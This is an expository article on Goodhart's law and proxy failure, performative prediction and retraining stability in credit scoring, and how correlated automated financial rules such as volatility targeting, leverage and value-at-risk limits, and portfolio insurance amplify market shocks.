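# Goodhart's law and system-wide effects in automated economic decision rules

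## Indicators, decision rules and Goodhart's law

Banks, funds and shops use automated rules for many economic decisions, such as whom to lend to, what to charge and when to sell. Each rule uses a measurable indicator that usually correlates with what its owner cares about, such as whether a borrower will repay, because that outcome cannot be observed directly. Acting on the indicator may weaken this correlation, and many similar rules acting at once may turn a small shock into a large one.

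Some funds that hold shares and cash promise investors steady risk and use a rule called volatility targeting to provide it. The manager measures volatility, the typical size of recent price swings, and sets the proportion of the fund in shares equal to a target divided by the measured volatility. With a target of 10% a year and measured volatility of 10%, the fund holds only shares. If measured volatility rises to 12.5%, the proportion in shares falls to 80%, and a $1 billion fund must sell about $200 million of shares. At 20%, half the fund must be in cash. When volatility falls, the fund buys shares again.

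Volatility is used here as an indicator, or proxy, for the danger of a large loss in the weeks ahead. An indicator is a measurable quantity that stands in for something important but hard to measure. The formula is a decision rule, a procedure that turns indicators into actions. This rule is fixed, but a computer can also learn decision rules from data.

The fund's selling pushes the price down a little. Price impact is how far a given amount of buying or selling moves the price, and it is small in a busy market but can be large when buyers are scarce. The drop raises the next volatility reading, which triggers another sale. This is a feedback loop, in which a rule's action changes the indicator that the rule uses next. For one fund in a big market, the effect is too small to notice. If a hundred funds apply the same formula to the same prices, they sell on the same afternoon, and their combined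 impact may be large. Similar actions at the same time are called correlated behaviour, whatever their cause.

### Goodhart's remark and the British money targets

The best-known warning about indicators comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England in the 1970s. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new way of managing money and credit. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper reprinted in 1984, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". The Bank's economists had estimated equations for how much money people and firms wish to hold. One of them, Lionel Price, thought the equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". His colleague Hacche re-examined that verdict in the light of later experience in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*.

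At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart proposed a law: a statistical regularity that people have observed will usually collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes it as a "humorous, throwaway line" with no deep analysis behind it. He had noticed that the relationships between money and incomes had broken down in many countries by 1975, and that the damage seemed worst for whichever measure of money the central bank had targeted. Unfortunately, he gives no figures for that comparison, and only the comparison can separate the effect of targeting from the disruption that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have caused anyway.

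Britain had not yet published a money target when he spoke. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010), written by an economist who worked under Goodhart, dates the first to July 1976. The target was growth of about 12% over the year in M3, a broad measure made up of cash and bank deposits. Ministers soon moved to £M3, which excludes deposits in foreign currency. In 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government built a multi-year strategy on £M3, with a target range of 7 to 11% that was to fall to 4 to 8% by 1983–84. £M3 overshot almost at once, but the government still cut interest rates in July 1980 because inflation had begun to fall and the economy was in recession. Hotson reports that Gordon Richardson, the Bank's governor, compared £M3 to a garden thermometer that must be broken because it shows warmth when there is frost on the trees.

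In October 1985 the government suspended the target. It explained that forcing £M3 back into range would require tighter policy than other indicators justified (Hansard, the official record of Parliament). It then set a new range of 11 to 15%. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) joked that everybody would ignore the new target, so £M3 would become as good as gold by Goodhart's law. By October 1986 broad money was growing at 18% a year, according to a question in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1986). The Chancellor gave up an explicit target for broad money on 17 March 1987 (Hansard, 1987).

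The problem was the velocity of money, which is national income in cash terms divided by the stock of money. In the Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*, a lecture of October 1986, Richardson's successor Robin Leigh-Pemberton explained that velocity had risen fairly steadily from the end of the war to 1979 and had then fallen by 4% a year. Money growth of 12%, for example, now went with income growth of only about 8%. £M3 had met two of its past six annual targets, one of them after ministers had raised the range. Inflation had meanwhile dropped from over 20% to around 3%, so the government was getting the lower inflation it wanted while missing its targets for the proxy, money growth.

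This episode is weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than the many writers who cite it suppose. Leigh-Pemberton attributed much of the change to deregulation. The government ended exchange controls in 1979 and direct limits on banks' balance sheets in 1980, and banks began to compete hard for mortgages and deposits. Accounts that paid no interest or required seven days' notice fell from 71% of the big London banks' deposits in 1980 to 41% in 1985. Companies and financial institutions built up deposits for reasons largely unrelated to their spending plans. All of this could have happened without a target for £M3. Hotson reports that equations for M1, a narrower measure that the Treasury had opposed as a target in 1977, also broke down, partly because banks started to pay interest on current accounts. He also recalls that the Bank had no usable equation for broad money in 1976, which makes it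 hard to say exactly what collapsed.

The statistical relationship for £M3 may never have broken down. Taylor's *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money* estimates an equation for £M3 that forecasts 1981 to 1985 well, provided it includes the interest rate on the new high-interest cheque accounts. This suggests that the older equations lacked a variable. Officials in 1980 could not have included that rate, however, because the accounts did not yet exist.

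Goodhart himself thought targets could be useful. He argued for them inside the Bank, Hotson writes, because politicians almost always wanted to put off raising interest rates and a published target might counteract that.

The wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. It changes Goodhart's claim, which was about a regularity, a relationship between two quantities. That relationship can break down while the number itself stays perfectly accurate. In a teaching dialogue from Lancaster University, an imaginary government tries to slow population growth by restricting the sale of wedding rings. Couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, so the count of rings sold is still exact but no longer has anything to do with births. Strathern's wording also brings to mind people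 who chase a score because someone judges them by it, which suits schools and sales teams. Goodhart's wording fits the volatility fund much better, because the fund uses a reading to control its own risk, without judging anyone.

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas published a related but more rigorous argument, now known as the Lucas critique. Forecasters fitted large systems of equations to past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the equations describe how people behaved under the old policy, and that people will change their behaviour when the policy changes. For example, past data might show low unemployment in years of high inflation. If a government keeps inflation high to exploit this pattern, firms will come to expect the inflation and adjust their hiring, leaving unemployment no lower than before. Predicting the effect of a policy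 therefore requires a model of what people want and what constrains them. Goodhart thinks his own law contains the core of this argument and is rather more general, because officials who have announced a target may also change their own behaviour, or ignore others' manipulation of the figure, so that they can claim success.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Proxy failure occurs when acting on an indicator causes it to lose its link with what it stood for. Goodhart's sentence gives no mechanism for this. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. The paper uses G for the goal and M for the proxy, and starts with a decision maker who accepts only cases in which M is above a threshold.

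In the regressional variant, M is G plus random noise, so anyone who selects for high M also selects for lucky noise. Suppose a pension fund hires the investment managers with the best past returns, and that returns are the sum of skill and luck, which are independent and follow bell curves of the same width. A manager whose record beats the average by 6 percentage points then has, on average, 3 points of extra skill and 3 points of luck, and the luck can't be expected to recur. Every imperfect proxy has this defect, but it is the mildest of the four variants because the fund still does better than it would by hiring at random.

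Extremal failure occurs when a rule pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship. Among ordinary corporate bonds, those with higher promised yields may well have earned investors more. A rule based on this pattern that buys the highest-yielding bonds will end up with bonds yielding 25%, whose issuers are close to default. The rule's estimate of the relationship may be correct for yields of 3% to 7%, but the relationship does not hold at 25%.

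In the causal variant, someone intervenes to move the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. In Britain, higher interest rates were slow to restrain £M3, so the authorities sold the public more government bonds than they needed to cover the deficit. This held down £M3 because buyers paid from their bank deposits, but a person who swaps a deposit for a bond need not spend any less. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a builder who relies on a model of wind speeds and puts up so many windmills that they slow the wind. The volatility fund is in much the same position once its sales are large enough to move the price.

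In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, other people make an indicator less reliable by pursuing their own aims, as when a loan applicant raises a credit score without becoming more likely to repay. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a published prediction formula whose inputs people can distort at a cost in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*. They find that, other things equal, people distort an input more when the formula gives it more weight.

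The variants often occur together but need different repairs. More data may correct a relationship learned from too narrow a range, but it will not stop an applicant who has studied the formula from gaming it. Relying on a proxy is not always harmful, and *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, formally examines when it helps and when it harms.

### When every rule works and the system fails

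In all four variants of Goodhart's law, a proxy stops tracking its goal. Automated rules can also do harm while every proxy still tracks its goal. One example is the limits that banks and funds place on their own risk.

Leverage is assets divided by the owner's own capital. A bank with $100 of assets and $10 of capital has leverage of 10. If the assets lose 5% of their value, capital halves to $5, leverage rises to 19, and the bank must sell $45 of assets to get back to 10. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio is estimated to have only a small, stated probability of exceeding. A one-day figure of $1 million at 1% means the bank expects a worse loss on about one day in a hundred. If the bank caps this figure, it has to sell when markets become more volatile and the estimate rises above the cap.

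Suppose true bad news arrives and fifty firms with limits of this kind all sell. Each has read its indicator correctly, because losses have become more likely. Each sale reduces the firm's exposure, as the rule's designer intended. But when all fifty sell at once, there are few buyers, and the price falls much further than the news warranted, causing losses for people who followed no such rule. The indicators have not failed, and if anything, the selling makes the high volatility reading more accurate.

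This is system-wide failure, and it can happen without proxy failure. When borrowers learn to game a small lender's scoring formula, the score becomes unreliable and the lender makes some bad loans, but the financial system is barely affected. Both kinds of failure can also happen together. When volatility is high mainly because funds have been selling, it is a poorer guide to whatever first disturbed the market.

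An inspector could examine each of the fifty firms, find that every rule does its job, and still miss the danger. Testing a rule on past prices can also miss it if fewer firms were following the rule when those prices formed.

### Herding and common response

Economists use "herding" to mean following the observed actions of others against one's own information, which is narrower than the everyday sense, where people tend to use it whenever many firms sell together. A fund is herding if its analysts think a share is cheap but it sells because its rivals are selling. The price then doesn't reflect the analysts' opinion. If the fund and its rivals all sell because they read the same profit warning, they are responding to common information, and the fall in price may be justified. Trading records could look identical in the two cases.

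Changing what traders can see distinguishes herding from a shared reaction to news. If a fund that herds can't see its rivals' trades, it keeps its shares, while funds that read the profit warning sell as before. An experimenter can hide the trades, but someone working from market records usually has to infer how the funds would have acted without seeing them, which is easy to get wrong.

When firms share rules, it is harder to tell imitation from a common response to a shared indicator. A volatility fund reacts to prices that other funds' sales have already moved, so one fund's selling does set off the next. But the fund isn't overriding a private opinion to copy the others. Its rule would have triggered a sale at the same reading whatever the cause, so this is a common response to a shared indicator, transmitted through the price. Much the same is true of lenders that all buy their scores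 from one supplier. This is an example of monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same model, data or supplier. Discouraging imitation would not help in either case. Making the rules differ from firm to firm might, but if the bad news is true and serious enough, different rules may well trigger the same sale.

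## Theory of how using an indicator changes it

A model of Goodhart's law has to describe how people respond once a rule uses an indicator, and what the rule's owner does when the new data arrive. Economists and computer scientists have built several such models, often using lending as an example. In these models, whether the rule stops changing is a separate question from how useful the indicator still is once it has, though the two are easy to confuse.

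### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely. When the bank later retrains its model by estimating the weights again on recent loans, the data include some defaults that its own rates helped to cause.

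The paper treats this as a map from models to data, which gives the mix of applicants and outcomes that would follow from each set of weights the bank might use. The shift is the change in this mix when the bank changes its weights. The bank doesn't know the map and sees only the data its current weights produce.

A stable point is a set of weights that fits the data it produces better than any other set would, so retraining returns the same weights. The best point is the set with the smallest average error when the bank judges each set on the data that set would produce. The two usually differ because retraining compares all sets on the same data, without accounting for how each set would change that data.

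The paper illustrates this with a biased coin, and its formulas carry over to a simple loan book. Suppose 70% of applicants with a certain warning sign default if the bank ignores the sign, and 30% of the others do. Once the bank sets interest rates by its forecasts, each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50% moves the actual default rate by a fifth of a point in the same direction. At the stable point, the bank forecasts 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates. At the best point, meaning the one with the lowest forecasting error, it forecasts 83% and 17%, while the actual rates are 77% and 23%. These forecasts are biased, but the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the outcomes are more lopsided and so easier to predict. The bank achieves this lower error by making borrowers with the warning sign default more often.

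### When retraining settles

Suppose the bank's score uses a single indicator, and each retraining sets the indicator's weight to 2 plus b times its current weight. The 2 is the weight the data would support if the bank gave the indicator no weight. The number b is how much the new weight rises for each unit of current weight.

| b | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Outcome |
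|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.88 | settles at 4 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 2 | 4.4 | 7.28 | 10.74 | 14.88 | runs away |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.38 | settles at 1.33 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 2.48 | −0.98 | 3.17 | swings ever wider |

With b = 0.5, each round halves the weight's distance from the stable point at 4. With b = 1.2, there is still a stable point, at −10, but each round increases the weight's distance from it by 20%.

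In lending, b is positive when the bank's decisions are self-fulfilling. The more the bank charges people who have a warning sign, the more of them default, and the stronger the link between the sign and default looks in the next data. When applicants learn to hide the sign, b is negative because the link looks weaker in the next data. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. A value above 1 would require a very strong response and could not last, since default rates can't exceed 100%. The runaway feedback would more likely end with the bank refusing everyone who has the sign.

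Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version for models with many weights. Retraining converges to a single stable point if εβ/γ is less than 1, where ε is how far the data move for each unit of change in the weights, β is how strongly the slope of the error measure reacts to a change in the data or the weights, and γ is how sharply the error curves upward around the best fit. In the one-indicator example with squared error, εβ/γ equals the absolute value of b. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may not converge. The stable and best points also lie close together when ε is small, so the difference matters little to a bank whose borrowers barely respond.

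When a score has several inputs, retraining can push applicants from gaming one input to gaming another. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated a score with three inputs whose true weights are 3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first regression put a weight of 3.04 on the first input, people gamed that input, and the next regression cut its weight to 0.06 and put 2.09 on the second. People then gamed the second input, and the weight on the first went back up to 3.11. The average squared error alternated between roughly 4,000 and 600, and after a thousand rounds it was over 11,000. The first regression's error would have been about 0.27 without gaming.

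### People who pay to alter their inputs

A statistician could instead anticipate the gaming before publishing the score. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model of a published formula, the statistician has clean past data and knows what it costs future applicants to alter each input. Each applicant alters an input until a further change would cost as much as it adds to the score. The right correction depends on the form of this cost.

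Suppose the clean data give an input a weight of 2, and altering the input by a units is as bad for an applicant as losing 2a² points, whatever the input's true value. Every applicant then adds half a unit, which raises their score by 1 point. The statistician can correct for this by keeping the weight at 2 and subtracting 1 point from every score.

For items in financial statements, the cost of a distortion may depend on its size relative to the true value. If overstating by a costs 2a² divided by the true value, a weight of 2 leads every applicant to overstate the input by 50%. Applicants with larger true values then gain more points, so subtracting a constant would not correct the scores. The weight has to be lowered to about 1.46. Applicants then overstate by 37%, which makes the effective weight on the true value 1.46 times 1.37, or 2, as originally intended.

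Hennessy and Goodhart also examine ridge regression, a common method for scores with many inputs. It minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks the weights and keeps the model from fitting noise. Statisticians usually choose the penalty size that predicts best on unmanipulated data. If they then use the weights without correcting for gaming, all scores come out too high. When all inputs are equally hard to alter, the excess is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A heavier penalty would reduce this bias too.

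Correcting the scores removes the bias, but applicants still waste resources on gaming. The statistician's predictions are now as good as they would be without gaming, so the statistician has no reason to care what applicants spend on it. In the first example, each applicant spends the equivalent of half a point to gain 1 point, which the correction then takes away. Applicants keep doing this because anyone who stopped would score a point too low. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a planner who counted this waste would choose a heavier penalty than the statistician does.

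For costs of other forms, they propose a general procedure that takes each candidate set of weights, alters the old data as applicants facing those weights would alter theirs, and then measures the fit. They also find that averaging different models reduces the waste. If two models rely on entirely different inputs and would provoke equally costly gaming, averaging them halves the cost.

### Why a score should lean less on what people can fake

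In Hennessy and Goodhart's main examples, all applicants face the same manipulation costs, so a corrected score is as informative as before. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, let people differ in how well they game. A borrower's indicator is the sum of a natural level, which the bank wants to know, and a boost equal to the borrower's gaming ability times the weight the bank puts on the indicator. The bank then can't tell whether a high indicator comes from a high natural level or from skill at gaming.

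In their numerical example, natural levels and gaming ability vary equally and independently. Data from before anyone games the indicator support a weight of 1. If the bank uses that weight, half the variation in the indicator comes from gaming, and by their formula retraining lowers the weight to 0.5. This discourages gaming, so the next retraining raises the weight to 0.8. The following rounds give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68. This alternation corresponds to the negative b in the table, which is about −0.64 near the stable point.

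The best weight is about 0.59. At 0.68 the bank is using its data as well as it can, so a slightly lower weight by itself barely reduces accuracy, while less gaming makes the data noticeably better. Sticking to the lower weight is hard. Once the bank uses 0.59, a new regression gives 0.74, which would fit the current data better, but the bank has to keep 0.59 because borrowers would respond to the higher weight.

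The gain is modest in this example. The average squared error is 0.32 at the stable weight and 0.29 at the best one. At the original weight it is 1, which is no better than ignoring the indicator. The gain can be much larger when the people with the highest natural levels tend to be the worst at gaming. The best weight here is lower than the stable one, whereas in the loan example the best forecasts were more extreme than the stable ones. A forecaster gains accuracy by relying more on a self-fulfilling indicator and less on one that people can fake.

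A single lender in a competitive market may be unable to underuse data in this way. Frankel and Kartik point out that doing so puts a bank at a disadvantage to its rivals, so they expect competition among many banks to lead to the stable weight. The designer of a widely used credit score has more freedom. Frankel and Kartik advise such a designer to give relatively more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history and less to the share of the credit limit in use, if the history is harder to manipulate. The advice can reverse when gaming ability is worth knowing about, or when the "gaming" is useful effort, such as studying for an exam.

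### Several predictors and one population

When two lenders draw on the same borrowers, the weights they give an indicator can be unstable even if each lender's weight would settle on its own. Suppose that raising either lender's weight by 1 raises its own next estimate of the weight by 0.5 and the other lender's by 0.6. If both weights rise by 1, both next estimates rise by 1.1, and the increase grows with each retraining. Retraining tests on either lender alone would detect only the 0.5 effect and miss the instability.

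Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give the general condition for retraining to converge. They put all the effects of one learner on another into a matrix. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which repeated rounds eventually multiply a disturbance, is below 1. An earlier condition by Narang and colleagues combined the effects into a single number that ignores who affects whom. For three lenders in a ring, each affecting only the next by 0.8, the earlier number is 1.39, which fails the test, while the spectral radius is 0.8, which passes.

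When the spectral radius is above 1, there is no general guarantee that a system can be learned. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems in which every learning method accumulates losses in proportion to time, although their proof covers only a limited period, about ten rounds for a spectral radius of 1.05. Other systems above 1 may still be learnable. Nobody has a good way to measure the spectral radius in a real market, because each entry in the matrix describes how one firm's model would have changed if another firm had used a different one. In the records, that influence would look much like both firms reacting to the same news.

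Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, show what can happen beyond the threshold. Their motivating case is a group of hedge funds forecasting the same price. Each fund's influence on the outcome corresponds to its capital, and higher forecasts push the outcome down. This negative effect seems to fit forecasts of a share's future return better than forecasts of its price, because buying today raises the price and so reduces the return still to come. After each round, every fund adjusts its weights by a small step whose size depends on its learning rate.

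For a given group of funds, small enough learning rates lead to the stable point, which in this model is also the best point. But for any given learning rate, the dynamics become chaotic once the funds' total influence passes a certain level. Chaotic here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating again. In the simulation, the stable weight is 0.7. With total influence of 14 and a learning rate of 0.05, the weight jumps irregularly throughout the 100 rounds, and it still does when the funds work from noisy samples.

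In the chaotic run, the paper's equations give a b of about −2.2 near the stable point, so each error changes sign and more than doubles. But the weights must stay between 0 and 1, so the swings can't keep growing as they do in the last row of the retraining table, and they become irregular instead.

The proof of chaos assumes that all the funds start with the same model and use the same learning rate, so their models always remain identical. The funds in effect act as one very large fund, and adding more funds matters only if they bring more capital. Piliouras and Yu note that the result also holds for a single agent with enough influence. The proof is therefore better evidence about monoculture than about competition, and it does not show whether funds with different models would be more stable.

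### Strong and abrupt responses

The results showing that retraining converges assume that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls such restrictions "patently false in practice", because many decisions depend on a cut-off. In Wisconsin, for example, schools help pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, and the actual chance jumps at that point. A lender that approves everyone above a certain score creates the same kind of jump.

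Perdomo and colleagues had already given an example in which no forecast is stable. The outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is less, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the problem by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. In the example, the forecaster could use 0.50 half the time and 0.49 the other half. Half the outcomes would then be zeros and half ones, and no single forecast would do noticeably better on them. They prove that a learning method always produces a stable mixture if its average error ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, and it extends to several learners. A lender using such a mixture, though, might give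 two identical applicants different answers.

Randomness also avoids a computational problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when εβ/γ is slightly above 1, a single stable model may still exist, but finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. There is probably no efficient method for doing that. The result holds even with squared error and data that shift linearly, as in the retraining table but with many weights.

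Farina and Perdomo's deployment paper addresses a more practical constraint, which is how often a model can be replaced. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of observations a day but introduce a new model only a few dozen times a year. The number of deployments their method needs to find a stable mixture of models is roughly proportional to the number of weights, and it grows only slowly as the required accuracy increases. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is itself a stable model. However, a stable model may still be far from the best one.

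### Knowledge, costs and speed

These models differ in what they assume people know. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model and in Frankel and Kartik's, applicants know the formula that scores them. The statistician must know the cost of altering each input, which Björkegren and colleagues estimated for their field test in Kenya. Perdomo and colleagues assume less about the bank's knowledge, but they require that the same scoring model always produces the same mix of data, which rules out borrowers who get better at gaming with practice.

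They also assume that people have finished responding before the bank retrains. The bank can move only part of the way to each new estimate, but whether this makes the weight settle depends on the sign of b. If the bank moves halfway and b = −1.2, each round leaves a tenth of the previous error, and the weight settles almost at once. If b = 1.2, the error still grows, by 10% a round instead of 20%. Small steps work in Piliouras and Yu's model because the funds' forecasts push the outcome in the opposite direction. In a self-fulfilling loop, the bank needs something that restrains the weight, such as the penalty Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest for moving away from a fixed reference value. If that value is 0 and the penalty counts as much as the squared error, b falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the weight settles at 2.5. However, the bank then no longer uses the weight that best fits its data.

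An indicator can stay informative despite gaming if everyone distorts it by the same amount or proportion, because the order of applicants doesn't change. It can also stay informative if better borrowers find it easier to improve their readings, as Frankel and Kartik note, since the gaming then separates good borrowers from bad ones. Otherwise it keeps only part of its information. In their example, natural levels account for all the variation in the indicator before the bank uses it. Once the bank does, they account for 50% at the original weight of 1, 68% at the stable weight and 74% at the best weight. If gaming ability were three times as spread out, the share at the stable weight would be about 40%.

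Using a self-fulfilling indicator strengthens its relationship with the outcome, whereas Goodhart's law would suggest that the relationship weakens. In the loan example, the gap in default rates between applicants with and without the warning sign is 40 percentage points before the bank uses the sign and 50 at the stable point. The bank's own interest rates account for a fifth of the 50-point gap, but checking forecasts against outcomes would not reveal this.

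## Theory of how many similar rules amplify a shock

In the retraining models, a rule's weights change as its owner learns from new data. A rule can also stay fixed while its trades move the price it responds to. A small shock then spreads further if the rules sell more after each 1% fall or if that selling moves the price more.

### Funds that keep their leverage fixed

Adrian and Shin (2008), in *Liquidity and Leverage*, work through the arithmetic of an investor who always returns to the same leverage. A fund with $100 million of assets, $90 million of debt and $10 million of capital has leverage of 10. A 1% price fall leaves $99 million of assets and $9 million of capital, which supports only $90 million of assets, so the fund sells $9 million of shares, nine times its loss, and repays debt. After a 1% rise, it would buy $9 million.

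In US data from 1963 to 2006, Adrian and Shin find that commercial banks kept their leverage roughly constant as their assets grew and shrank. Securities dealers, including the big Wall Street investment banks, raised their leverage when their assets grew, so they bought more in booms and sold more in slumps than a fixed leverage target would have required.

One such fund hardly affects the market. But suppose funds using this rule own $100 billion of the same shares, and selling $18 billion of them lowers the price by 1%. After a 1% fall, the funds sell $9 billion, which lowers the price by another 0.5%. They then sell roughly half as much as before, which lowers the price by another 0.25%, and so on.

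Loop gain, k, is the further price move that automated trades cause for each unit of the move that triggers them. Here k is 0.5. Every part of the fall triggers sales, whatever caused it, so the total fall is the initial 1% plus k times the total. If D is the total fall in per cent, then D = 1 + kD, so D = 1/(1 − k).

| Funds' holdings | k | Initial fall | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total fall |
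|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 0.005% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 1.005% |
| $100 billion | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.125% | 2% |
| $160 billion | 0.8 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.64% | 0.51% | 5% |
| $200 billion | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | no limit |

The total fall grows much faster than the funds' holdings. Increasing the holdings by 60%, from $100 billion to $160 billion, increases the fall by 150%. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives the same multiplier for AI agents that manage clients' savings. Kohli calls the share of the market at which k reaches 1 the "critical share".

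The formula is accurate only for small moves because it treats k as constant, while the funds actually have fewer shares left to sell after each round. If nothing else changes and the rounds are calculated in dollars, the total move is about 1.9% for the $100 billion group and 3.3% for the $160 billion group. Even the $200 billion group stops at about 5%, after selling more than a third of its shares.

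### Why a cascade can limit itself

Price impact usually grows less than proportionally with the amount sold. Kohli uses a common approximation, the square-root law, under which selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. One explanation is that more buyers are waiting well below the current price than just beneath it.

Suppose a 1% fall triggers sales that push the price down another 1%. With proportional impact, k is 1 and the cascade has no limit. Under the square-root law, a total fall of D% triggers D times the sales but only √D times the impact, so D = 1 + √D and the price falls by 2.6%. If the first sales had twice the impact, the price would fall by 5.8%. The equation has a finite solution however strong the impact, because each extra dollar of selling moves the price less than the one before.

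The same equation amplifies small shocks by a larger factor. An initial fall of 0.1% would grow to about 1.2%, twelve times its size. Many rules don't respond to moves that small, which weakens this effect. The volatility-targeting agents in Kohli's model, for example, adjust only when their exposure is at least 5 percentage points off target. Impact in the model is also proportional to current volatility. If volatility doubles during the sell-off, so does the impact of a given sale, and the 2.6% fall becomes the 5.8% one.

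### Rules that buy after a fall

Some rules have a negative loop gain. A fund that keeps 60% of its money in shares and 40% in bonds has to buy shares when they fall. If the fund has $100 million and shares fall by 1%, its shares are worth $59.4 million out of $99.4 million. It needs $59.64 million in shares to get back to 60%, so it buys $0.24 million. Target-date retirement funds trade in a similar way.

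If such funds bought $9 billion of shares after a 1% fall in the market described above, k would be −0.5 and the total fall would be only 0.67%. Loop gains can be summed, so these funds would exactly offset the $100 billion of leveraged funds. But they would need $3.75 trillion of assets, because a fund without debt trades far less for each dollar it owns.

### Value-at-risk limits

A value-at-risk limit can force larger sales than a fixed-leverage rule. If a bank must keep its value-at-risk no higher than its capital, its maximum leverage is 1 divided by the value-at-risk per dollar of assets. At 10 cents per dollar, the maximum is 10. Suppose a 1% price fall also raises the value-at-risk estimate to 10.5 cents. A bank that started with $100 million of assets at that maximum now has $9 million of capital and may hold only $85.7 million of assets, so it sells $13.3 million instead of the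 $9 million it would sell under a fixed-leverage rule. If all the funds in the $100 billion group had this limit, k would rise from 0.5 to 0.74 and the total price fall would increase from 2% to 3.8%.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, define endogenous risk as the volatility that the financial system adds to the effect of news. They compare it to the wobble of London's Millennium Bridge, where pedestrians who steadied themselves against a small sway pushed it further in the same direction. In their model, banks with a value-at-risk limit trade with investors who buy more when prices are low. The banks are otherwise indifferent to risk, so any feedback must come from the limit.

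The limit can lower or raise volatility, depending on how much capital the banks have. With plenty of capital, they buy when the price falls, and volatility stays below the 40% a year that outside shocks alone would produce. When capital is low, a price fall uses up so much of it that the banks have to sell, and volatility rises well above 40%. Unrelated assets also start to fall together, because the same banks are selling them. In simulations in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001), widespread use of such limits makes price troughs deeper and longer.

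The direction of these effects is better supported than their size. Danielsson and colleagues report that almost any choice of parameters gives the same pattern, but they had not estimated the model from market data. The banks in their model also know the true volatility, whereas real risk systems estimate it from past prices and may react late. In a model of bank lending, *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* finds that a value-at-risk rule usually deepens downturns but can sometimes soften the effect of loan defaults on banks.

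Danielsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, had earlier proposed a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." He argues that a risk forecast, unlike a weather forecast, changes what it predicts, because banks act on it. Models estimated in calm years, when some banks buy while others sell, are a poor guide to a crisis in which they all sell. His main example is 1998, when the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40 after Russia's default. A bank with a fixed value-at-risk limit would have had to sell 60% of its holdings of those assets.

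The corollary overstates regulators' responsibility. Danielsson accepts that banks with similar models and incentives can cause a spiral without any regulation, and that regulation played no direct part in the 1987 crash. Regulators make matters worse if they push banks towards the same model. He also tested standard models and found that they often forecast badly in the 1990s. With one common type, losses exceeded the model's limit between 0.37 and 2.18 times as often as expected, depending on the asset and the data used. Poor statistics alone may explain errors like these, without any feedback.

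### Sales that look like bad news

Portfolio insurance creates a similar loop without debt. This strategy, which grew quickly in the 1980s, limits an investor's losses by selling shares as prices fall. It imitates a put option, a contract that gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. Hayne Leland was a founder of the largest firm that offered portfolio insurance. In Foresight's *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a 2011 review for the British government, he writes that a 1% fall often required selling 2% of the assets.

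Gennotte and Leland's *Market Liquidity, Hedging and Crashes* (1990) tries to explain how portfolio insurers' sales of only about 0.2% of the market's value could have contributed to a 20% fall in October 1987. In a traditional model, investors have a fixed view of what shares are worth, so they buy eagerly when the price drops. Leland calculates that in this model, sales of that size would lower the price by about 0.012%.

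In Gennotte and Leland's model, some investors have private information about the value of shares, and others try to infer it from the price. When the price falls, the second group can't tell whether informed investors are selling on bad news or portfolio insurers are selling by formula, so they lower their estimate of the shares' value and hold back from buying. The lower price leads the insurers to sell more, and at some point the price can suddenly fall much further.

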